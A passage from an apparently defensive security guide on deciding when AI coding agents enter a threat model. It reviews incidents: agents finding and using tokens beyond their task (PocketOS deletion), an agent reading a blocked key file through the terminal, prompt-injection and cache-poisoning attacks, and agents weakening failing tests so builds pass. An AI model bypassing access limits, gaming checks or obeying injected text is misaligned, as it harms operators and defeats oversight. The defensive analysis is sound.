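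NVIDIA would keep all persistent secrets away from agents. Limiting network access is not enough, because its testers persuaded some agents to reveal secrets in their chat replies when the agents had no other way to send them out. NVIDIA makes an exception for tasks that need a credential, which should then be short-lived, narrow in scope and revoked as soon as the task ends. The exception is necessary because an agent that deploys software must have some access to the live system. The rule identifies tools that need attention, but a team can't always respond by taking the credentials away.

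### The rules applied to the six cases

In the table, "yes" means the harm depended on the conditions in the rule, and "no" means the same harm could have happened with a tool that passes the rule. The Nx row covers only the part of the attack that used agents, the hostile-text row refers to the Copilot CLI test, and the AWS row is based on the Financial Times's account. The last two rows describe setups that are harmless as long as nobody tampers with the tool's own software, so a "yes" there is a false alarm.

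| Case | Can execute | No approval of each step | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Holds live credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx malware | Yes | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Opening a hostile project | Yes, counting the host program | No | No | No | Yes, if the machine holds keys |
| Hostile text on a web page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, counting the cache | Yes, counting the cache |
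| AWS outage | Yes | Probably | No | No | Yes |
| PocketOS deletion | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *Harmless:* unattended agent in an empty virtual machine with no network | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Harmless:* autocomplete on a laptop with production keys | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The approval rule misses two cases because approval settings cover only what the model proposes in a session the developer controls. The Nx malware started its own session with approval off, so the developer's settings made no difference. In the project-opening tests, the code ran before the model proposed anything.

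The execution rule would fail in a similar way if a team applied it only to the model. Claude Code's Plan mode falls below L3, but trusting a hostile folder would presumably still start the project's programs. The rule covers this case only if "the tool" includes the host program.

Neither rule about hostile text covers the AWS and PocketOS cases, because no outsider's text contributed to the damage. Under Meta's Rule of Two, those agents needed only properties B and C to cause it, the same two that Meta's example of an internal coding agent has. Meta says the rule does not cover mistakes or excessive privileges, but a team that used it as its only test could have approved both setups.

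Nx is a less obvious case, because the malware's request was hostile text. But restricting what the developer's agent normally reads would not have kept that request out, because the malware submitted it as the user. Cutting the agent's outward connection would not have helped either, because ordinary code did the uploading. In practice, a team applying the trifecta would often reach the right answer and include a laptop agent anyway, because such agents commonly have all three abilities, but that reason had little to do with the attack.

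In the project-opening case, the hostile settings never had to pass through the model. One could stretch the Rule of Two by treating the host program as the agent and the settings file as an untrustworthy input. The rule would then require supervision, but the developer's answer to the trust dialog might count as that, and the code would still run.

Cline is the hardest case for these rules. According to its permission lists, the triage agent read strangers' text and could change things but had access to almost nothing sensitive, which is the combination Willison objected to. Even with Ayzenberg's reply, the Rule of Two works here only if the team knows that the shared cache connects the agent to the publishing keys. The credentials rule also requires knowing this, because the agent never held those keys. The trifecta does worse, because Cline could have removed the agent's one API key, leaving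 it with no private data, and an attacker could still have used the cache to reach the publishing keys.

The credentials rule also needs to cover other data worth stealing, such as cryptocurrency wallets. According to Wiz, the earliest version of the Nx malware prompted agents to look for these wallets, which are valuable even on a machine with no access to a shared system. Wiz saw no successful thefts of wallets, but a developer could easily have lost one.

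### Whether better models make the text rules obsolete

Meta proposed the Rule of Two only "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Anthropic's results from August 2026 suggest that reliable detection and refusal may be getting closer, and one Anthropic employee wrote that the announcement of the results should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison reports that an outside company tested recent Claude models in Auto mode with 72 injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded.

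If all 720 attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% on attacks like these. But the testers made about ten attempts at each scenario, and attempts at the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only 72 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 4%. Neither figure covers attacks the testers didn't include. Willison doubts that Auto mode could stop a package whose documentation tells the agent to fetch model files with a malicious download tool before running the tests.

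Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper in which fourteen researchers attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of these defences were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, success rates rose above 90% against most of the defences.

Today's models are much better than the ones behind those defences, and the Anthropic result may hold up. If it does, fewer agents will need special treatment because of what they read. But the PocketOS deletion would still be possible, so it would be a mistake to make exposure to hostile text a condition for including an agent in the threat model.

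### The argument that an agent is just another developer tool

A sceptic could reject all of these rules. Package managers run strangers' installation scripts, editors run tasks stored in projects, and build scripts run arbitrary commands, all with the developer's rights. Companies have handled this for decades by protecting the developer's machine and account as a whole. Gumbley and Ryan, who want coding assistants in threat models, agree that developer environments were a recognised weak point long before agents arrived. The sceptic would conclude that a coding agent is one more privileged program, and that a separate entry for it would repeat what the threat model already covers under developers.

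Much of the evidence supports the sceptic. Ordinary code did most of the stealing in the Nx attack. Khan used a poisoned cache against Angular without involving an AI agent, and anyone with the PocketOS token could have deleted the volume. Adversa AI traces the dispute over folder trust to developers' older habit of treating opening a project as consent to run any shell commands it specifies. In all these cases, narrower permissions would have helped whether or not an agent was using them.

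Comparing agents to other developer tools doesn't justify leaving their controls as they are. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* also likens agents to editor tasks, package scripts and pipeline jobs, but concludes that they need stricter controls. In February 2026, the security company reported that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI did not ask for approval again when someone changed an MCP server's command in a folder the user had already trusted. All three vendors declined to treat this as a security bug. OpenAI's reviewer raised a fair concern that repeated prompts would tire users, but Mindgard replies that these settings rarely change. Visual Studio Code already asks users to confirm their trust when a server's configuration changes, and Cursor fixed a similar flaw in 2025. If an agent is just another developer tool, it should meet the same standard.

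Package managers and agents also differ, first in what can steer them. A package manager can safely download a README file that contains malicious instructions because it does not act on the text, but an agent might. To misuse a package manager, an attacker usually has to get code into a package or find a bug, whereas a bug report in plain English may be enough to misuse an agent. The Nx attack also began with text, but it relied on an ordinary programming error, which the maintainers could remove completely.

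An agent's choice of action is also not fixed in advance. NVIDIA distinguishes systems that follow a set path, systems that choose between paths at set points, and systems that decide freely what to do next and can loop back. An engineer can list every path through the first two kinds and check where outsiders' data might reach a sensitive tool. In the third kind, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that picks one of ten tools at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. NVIDIA suggests marking a session once it has received untrusted data, then blocking sensitive tools or requiring fresh approval for them. In a system that loops, however, the mark can soon apply to every later step.

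An installation script can be unpredictable too, since few developers read one before running it. But everyone who installs that version gets the same script, so one researcher who examines it can warn the rest, as StepSecurity did with the unauthorized Cline release. An agent chooses its actions during the session, in response to the developer's files and errors. It may act differently for another developer who makes the same request, and no outside researcher can examine those actions beforehand.

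The most important difference for accidents is that an agent may look for access beyond its task. A legitimate package manager that lacks a password prints an error and stops. The PocketOS agent searched for a token. Willison describes a similar search in Google's Antigravity, where hostile text had asked the agent for cloud keys. The project's settings blocked the product's file-reading tools from opening the file that held the keys, so the agent decided to read it with a terminal command. Security teams expect malware to try this, but they have less experience with legitimate tools that try to get around access restrictions.

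None of this increases the maximum damage a developer's account can do, and the sceptic is right that a company needs no new theory of permissions for agents. But with an agent, more people can cause that damage, it can happen without anyone intending it, and the team can't inspect the agent's actions in advance. The agent needs its own entry in the threat model because a general entry for "developer workstation" would not cover these differences.

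### One threshold for inclusion and others for defence

The execution rule and the credentials rule each cover all six cases if a team reads them generously, but each also raises a false alarm. Their false alarms are different, so requiring both conditions removes them. A team should include a coding tool in its threat model if both of the following are true:

- **It can act.** Its model or host program can run something, or can write something that another program will run.
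- **It can reach something that matters.** This includes credentials for shared or live systems, data the team can't afford to lose or reveal, and files or caches through which other programs would give it such access.

NVIDIA takes a similar view. It considers a sensitive tool fairly safe in a simple system that keeps untrusted data away from the tool, and a fully autonomous system fairly safe if it has no sensitive tools. It calls for further analysis when a complex system has sensitive tools.

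The absence of approval should not be a third condition. The transition point does depend on there being no human decision before the harm, but a setting that requires approval doesn't guarantee a real decision, because attackers can get around it and people approve almost everything. Neither the agent nor malware on the laptop can turn off a confirmation that the live system itself requires, however. Such a confirmation reduces what the tool can reach, so the second condition already covers it.

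The combined rule will still include some agents whose owners review every command carefully and never suffer harm. This is a fairly minor mistake, because including a tool in a threat model does not mean banning it. The rule would also include npm and most code editors, which belong in a threat model even though many teams probably leave them out.

There is therefore one threshold for including a tool in the threat model and others for choosing its defences. Once strangers' text can reach the agent, instructions to the model are no longer enough, and limits must be enforced outside the model. Once people stop approving each step, the live system's ability to delay or undo a deletion matters more. A tool may cross these thresholds in any order. Cline's agent read strangers' text and worked unattended from its first day, while the PocketOS agent caused harm without any hostile text.

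The combined rule's weakness is its second condition. A team can usually learn from the documentation whether a product executes commands, but finding out what those commands can reach is much harder, as it was with Cline's cache and PocketOS's token.

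## How a team can find the transition point in its own setup

To find the transition point, a team lists what each copy of the tool can do and reach, then works out what would happen if the tool did the worst thing that access allows. Someone has to inspect the actual machines, because the danger was not apparent from the permission lists at Cline, though they were accurate, or from the stated purpose of a token at PocketOS.

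The team should first agree on a list of losses it considers serious. Without one, almost every setup would seem to have passed the transition point, because any coding agent can damage a file. A small online shop might list exposure of customer data, an outage of more than an hour, and an unapproved release.

### Listing every place the tool runs

Each combination of place and settings needs its own entry, so the same product running in Manual mode on a laptop and in a nightly pipeline job gets two. Idle copies need entries too, because the Nx malware started agents that nobody was using. To find copies, a team can ask people and check its software inventory, pipeline files, invoices from AI companies, and the access tokens its own services have issued.

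NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, warns that a central list of agents is hard to keep when they run under local user accounts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, recommends keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any that are unregistered. A small company may be unable to block unregistered agents, but the comparison is still worth making, because otherwise the registry includes only the agents people remembered to report.

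### What to record for each place

| Question | What to write down | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| What can it execute? | Commands, tools, and programs the host program starts | Files that an editor or build job will run later |
| Which credentials can it reach? | Keys, tokens and signed-in sessions | Stray files, and caches shared with other jobs |
| Who can write what it reads or loads? | Everyone who can change its inputs | Error messages, package release notes, rule files |
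| Where can it send data? | Network addresses and connected services | Details it passes to an MCP server |
| Who checks before an action takes effect? | The person or program, and what they see | Checks the agent can alter |
| How long does an undo take? | The time the last test restore took | Stolen data, which has no undo |

Credentials will probably take the longest to check. NIST says people often leave agents' keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, and that an agent may find forgotten ones and use them to gain more access. The team should therefore search from the account the agent uses. For each key it finds, it should look up what the issuing service lets the key do instead of relying on the key's name. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also counts signed-in sessions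 as part of an agent's blast radius. Sessions are easy to overlook because they aren't in a file with an obvious name like "password".

The team then has to trace the files the tool can write. If another program reads those files, the team checks which credentials that program holds, then repeats the check for anything that program writes. In a pipeline, this may mean mapping every job that shares a cache, a build machine or a branch with the agent's job.

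A check counts only if the agent can't change it or pass it by itself. OWASP warns that agents sometimes make a build succeed by deleting or weakening the failing tests, so requiring tests to pass is a poor safeguard against an agent that can edit them. A check can also happen too early. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a system that checks permissions only at start-up and still relies on that result after an attacker has taken over one of its components.

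The team should measure the undo time by restoring a backup to a spare machine. Writing "we have backups" in this column isn't enough, because PocketOS could truthfully have written the same. The team also needs to know how soon anyone would notice the damage, since it may be reversible only for a limited time.

### Assuming the worst

Next, the team supposes that a stranger controls the agent and uses all the access on the list. It writes down the worst result in plain words, such as "someone copies the customer database", and counts the human decisions that would have to be made before that could happen. If no human decision is needed and the result is on the list of serious losses, the setup has passed the transition point.

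The team can assess later how likely the agent is to do such a thing. Colleagues will object that it never would, and it may be unlikely, but people are bad at guessing which routes an agent will find. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, advises designing controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Those practices are mainly for organizations that train or test very capable agents, but a team that buys such an agent gets the same abilities.

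### One agent in four setups

Suppose the online shop uses one company's AI coding tool in four ways. The shop's developers can propose code changes with their GitHub logins, but a colleague has to approve each change before it joins the main branch. A pipeline then releases whatever is on that branch. Builds of proposed changes run without live keys.

In the first setup, the developer has installed only the autocomplete extension. In the second, the developer uses the coding agent on a laptop and approves each command. In the third, the developer has turned on auto-approval and signed in to the live cloud account. In the fourth, the agent runs every night in the pipeline, updates the shop's third-party packages, tests the result and merges it directly into the main branch.

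| | 1. Suggestions only | 2. Each command approved | 3. Auto-approval and a cloud key | 4. Unattended pipeline job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can execute | Nothing | What the developer approves | Any command | Any command on the build machine |
| Credentials in reach | None it can use | GitHub login, test database | The same, plus the live cloud account | A token that can change the main branch |
| Who writes its inputs | Colleagues, authors of open files | Also authors of packages, bug reports and web pages | The same as in setup 2 | Package authors |
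| Where it can send data | The model's provider | Any address | Any address | Any address |
| Last check before harm | Developer accepts each line | Developer approves each command | None | Tests the agent can edit |
| Worst result | A bad suggestion | Lost work, leaked source code | Customer database copied or deleted | Hostile code released to customers |
| Undo | Seconds | About a day | A day for deletion, never for copying | Hours for the release, longer for customers |
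| Needs an entry in the threat model? | No | **Yes** | Yes | Yes |
| Past the transition point? | No | No | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| Control that changes it back | None needed | None needed | Take the cloud key off the laptop | Let the job propose changes but not merge them |

A setup can need an entry before it reaches the transition point. Setup 2 needs one because the agent can run commands and use a login for a shared system. It stays short of the transition point even if the developer approves every command without reading it, because the agent can't cause any of the losses on the shop's list of serious losses. If that list included a source code leak, whether Setup 2 had reached the transition point would depend on how carefully the developer reviewed commands, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command.

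Between setups 2 and 3, the developer turned on auto-approval and added a cloud key. With auto-approval alone, the worst result would still be lost work and leaked code, and if the developer had only added the key, a person would still have to approve each command before it ran. Whichever change came second took the agent past the transition point, even though the developer may have made it just to look at a log.

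Turning approval back on would restore the human decision, but the developer could still click to approve a command without reading it. Removing the key works better because it protects the database even when the agent follows a hostile instruction, and it lets the developer keep auto-approval. To read logs, the developer can sign in from a separate account that the agent can't use. A read-only login on the laptop would prevent deletion, but it would be a weaker fix because the agent could still send out any customer details in the logs.

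In setup 4, a person must approve each night's proposal before the pipeline releases it. The shop must enforce this on GitHub's side, with a token that cannot change the rule, and the agent's job must not share a cache with the release job. One proposal a day is few enough to read properly, but OWASP says reviewers tend to focus on the requested change and miss edits to other files, such as pipeline settings or the lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package. Here the lockfile is supposed to change, so a malicious version could look routine. OWASP also suggests refusing packages below a minimum age. A wait of a few days would have kept out the malicious Nx versions, which npm removed within hours.

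The "no" for setup 1 depends on what is installed. If the developer has the full agent but uses only its suggestions, malware can still start it in another mode, so that laptop belongs under setup 2 or 3.

### Putting numbers on the risk

A team that has found a setup like the third will want to know how urgent the problem is. The figures below are invented and show only how the arithmetic works. If *n* hostile texts reach an agent in a year and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

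1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a developer's agent reads ten hostile texts and each has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. A developer might accept that. If a company has 100 such developers, and every laptop holds a key to the same live account, their agents read 1,000 hostile texts in total. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%.

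| What the company changes | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.996% |
| Switches to a model that falls for half as many texts | 99.3% |
| Leaves the key on only five laptops | 39.5% |
| Does both | 22.2% |

At this scale, using a model twice as robust would hardly reduce the risk by itself. To bring the risk down to 10% without removing any keys, the company would need an attack success rate of about 0.01% per text, a hundredth of the hypothetical rate.

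The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a bad assumption for coding agents. The 100 developers probably use the same model with similar settings, and several may read the same popular page, so a text that fools one agent is likely to fool the rest. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a set of controls for coding agents, recommends using a different model for code review where practical, because two sessions of the same model can share blind spots.

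At the opposite extreme, the attempts are fully dependent. One text in a hundred fools every agent, the others fool none, and all 100 developers' agents read the same ten texts. The chance of any theft in a year falls from nearly 100% to 9.6%, but the average is still ten successful attacks a year. The company would have no thefts in about nine years out of ten, and in the other year it would usually lose the secrets on all 100 laptops to one text. If the attempts were independent, it would have about ten thefts in a typical year.

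Real companies are somewhere between these extremes, and few could say where. The dependent case may be the more dangerous one, because several years without an incident look like proof that the agents are safe. Attackers also learn which texts work and can reuse them, so a success rate measured in spring may be too low by autumn.

### Changes that call for a new check

An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as the team finishes it. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) calls this "threat model drift" and describes it happening as one developer adds a tool to an agent, another changes its standing instructions, and a third connects a plugin or a new memory store.

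| Change | What to ask again |
|---|---|
| A new MCP server or plugin | What can it reach, and who can update it? |
| Auto-approval, even for one command | Can the agent write anything that command will run? |
| A new key or login on the machine | What does the issuing service allow it to do? |
| A move into a pipeline | Who can trigger the job, and what reads its output? |
| A project opened to outside contributors | Who can now write what the agent reads? |
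| A new version of the tool or model | Did the vendor change any defaults? |

The first four usually have an obvious owner, so the person who makes the change can update the entry at the same time. Leath and Huang automate part of this with a scanner that examines each proposed code change and reports only the threats that the change adds. On a sample agent with five tools, the scanner took about three seconds to find 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. Leath and Huang are promoting their own tool, and the numbers don't show whether a human expert would agree with the nine threats. The scanner reads only code, so it would miss a key that someone saved on a laptop.

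No one inside the company owns the changes that vendors make, such as GitHub's change to how it clears caches, which came before the Cline attack. A scheduled review is the only practical way to catch these changes, and the NCSC likewise advises organizations to reassess regularly how much autonomy their agents have. Short-lived keys also help, because when a key expires after a month, someone has to decide whether the agent still needs it.

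### What to log

For each action, the host program should log the proposed command, whether it ran, the result, who or what approved it, and the settings and model version in use at the time. The agent's closing message is not a substitute for this log. For code changes, OWASP asks for a record of the approving developer's name and the model version, and these details are at least as useful for commands.

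To trace an injection, an investigator also has to know what the agent read. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends recording which tools a system used, what information it retrieved, and every change to identities and privileges. The log should also include blocked actions. NIST and its partners define a "near-miss" as an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. If the sandbox stops an agent from opening a key file, the team learns that the agent would have opened it without the sandbox.

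Logs are much less useful when the agent acts under the developer's name, because the cloud provider records that the developer deleted the database whether a person or an agent sent the request. NIST recommends giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user they work for.

The agent must not be able to edit the logs of its own actions. In one of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's examples, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends keeping logs where agents cannot write to them and holding any deletion request until a person has reviewed it.

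Full logs are large and repetitive, and they can contain the keys the team is trying to protect. The team should remove secrets before storing the logs and decide which events will alert someone. A good candidate is an agent opening a key file and then immediately connecting to an unknown address. The alert may come too late to prevent a theft that takes 28 seconds, but the team would know which key to cancel.

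Someone also has to be able to stop the agent. The NCSC advises cutting off both the network and the connection to the model. Cutting off only the model prevents new proposals, but a command the host program has already started may keep running.

### OWASP and AWS compared

OWASP's guidance is more useful than AWS's for the inventory because it treats a coding agent as something that acts on a machine, and it covers the keys, network access and MCP servers within the agent's reach. AWS concentrates on the code the agent produces and on stopping bad code before release. It ranks seven risks by severity, with prompt injection first and access through connected tools fifth. But it recommends giving each MCP server its own limited credential instead of the developer's, which would help in setup 3 if the cloud key came through such a server.

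AWS labels its controls as deterministic, reliant on a model's judgement, or reliant on a person, and these labels would be useful in the "who checks" column. Deterministic controls, such as a scan for passwords in code, give the same result every time. A team that labels its own safeguards this way can quickly see whether any would still work if the model were fooled and the reviewer were tired.

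Giving the agent security instructions doesn't affect the transition point, because they leave its access unchanged. AWS suggests starting with a file of such instructions, together with written specifications, and rates this as the highest impact for the lowest effort. That may be true for code quality, though AWS also says that these files don't guarantee secure output.

OWASP and AWS also disagree about review. OWASP wants a developer to approve all AI-generated code before it is merged. AWS wants approval for most changes but expects that automated checks may be enough for low-risk ones as the tools improve. Its reason is that people who have to approve everything start approving by reflex. The evidence on approval prompts supports AWS's position, provided that the agent doesn't decide which changes are low-risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise says that the system's designers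 or operators should choose which actions need approval.

### Current government guidance

Joint government guidance on agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, recommends threat modelling before deployment, expanding access in stages, and using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, the last recommendation would rule out much ordinary work on a payment system's code. Yet the guidance also describes approvals for high-impact actions, so it evidently allows for agents that attempt them. A team can reasonably apply the restriction to what the agent can reach, because an agent that works on payment code without access to the live payment system is a far smaller risk.

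The NCSC followed with interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. It recommends threat-modelling an agent's prompts, tools, networks and services, then using the results to choose further controls. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the agency is working with partners on formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. Actions that result from a hostile prompt injection count as instructed, so the theft through Copilot CLI would not qualify, though the PocketOS deletion probably would. Older security frameworks assume an attacker, so they tend to miss incidents without one. A team that copies only one definition into its reporting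 rules will miss one of these two kinds of incident.

NIST's more detailed standards are unfinished. In February, NIST was still asking companies how they might identify agents (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). It also plans versions of its standard security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed no draft of either as of 20 October. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December. Under an executive order of 29 September, US agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", which matters when searching for these documents.

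### What over-restriction costs

Banning agents or demanding approval for everything would spare a company most of this work, but developers would lose time and some would get around the rules. AWS warns against gates that slow teams down and that teams bypass. A developer who moves to a personal account on an unmanaged laptop has the same agent with fewer limits, and the company's inventory no longer lists it.

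Small delays also add up. Using invented figures again, suppose a control delays each of 100 developers by ten minutes a day. Over 220 working days, that is about 3,700 hours, roughly the working time of two people. Moving live keys off the laptops might take each developer an hour, once. If both controls prevent the same loss, the company should move the keys.

Long lists of recommendations cause a similar problem. Leath and Huang's scanner produced 204 for one moderately complex agent. They report that protecting stored data and secrets addressed nearly half of the threats in that example, so the order of work matters a great deal. A team should start with controls that prevent a serious loss, then drop the approval prompts that no longer protect anything. In the shop's third setup, once the cloud key is gone, a developer who is prompted before every test run mostly learns to click "yes".
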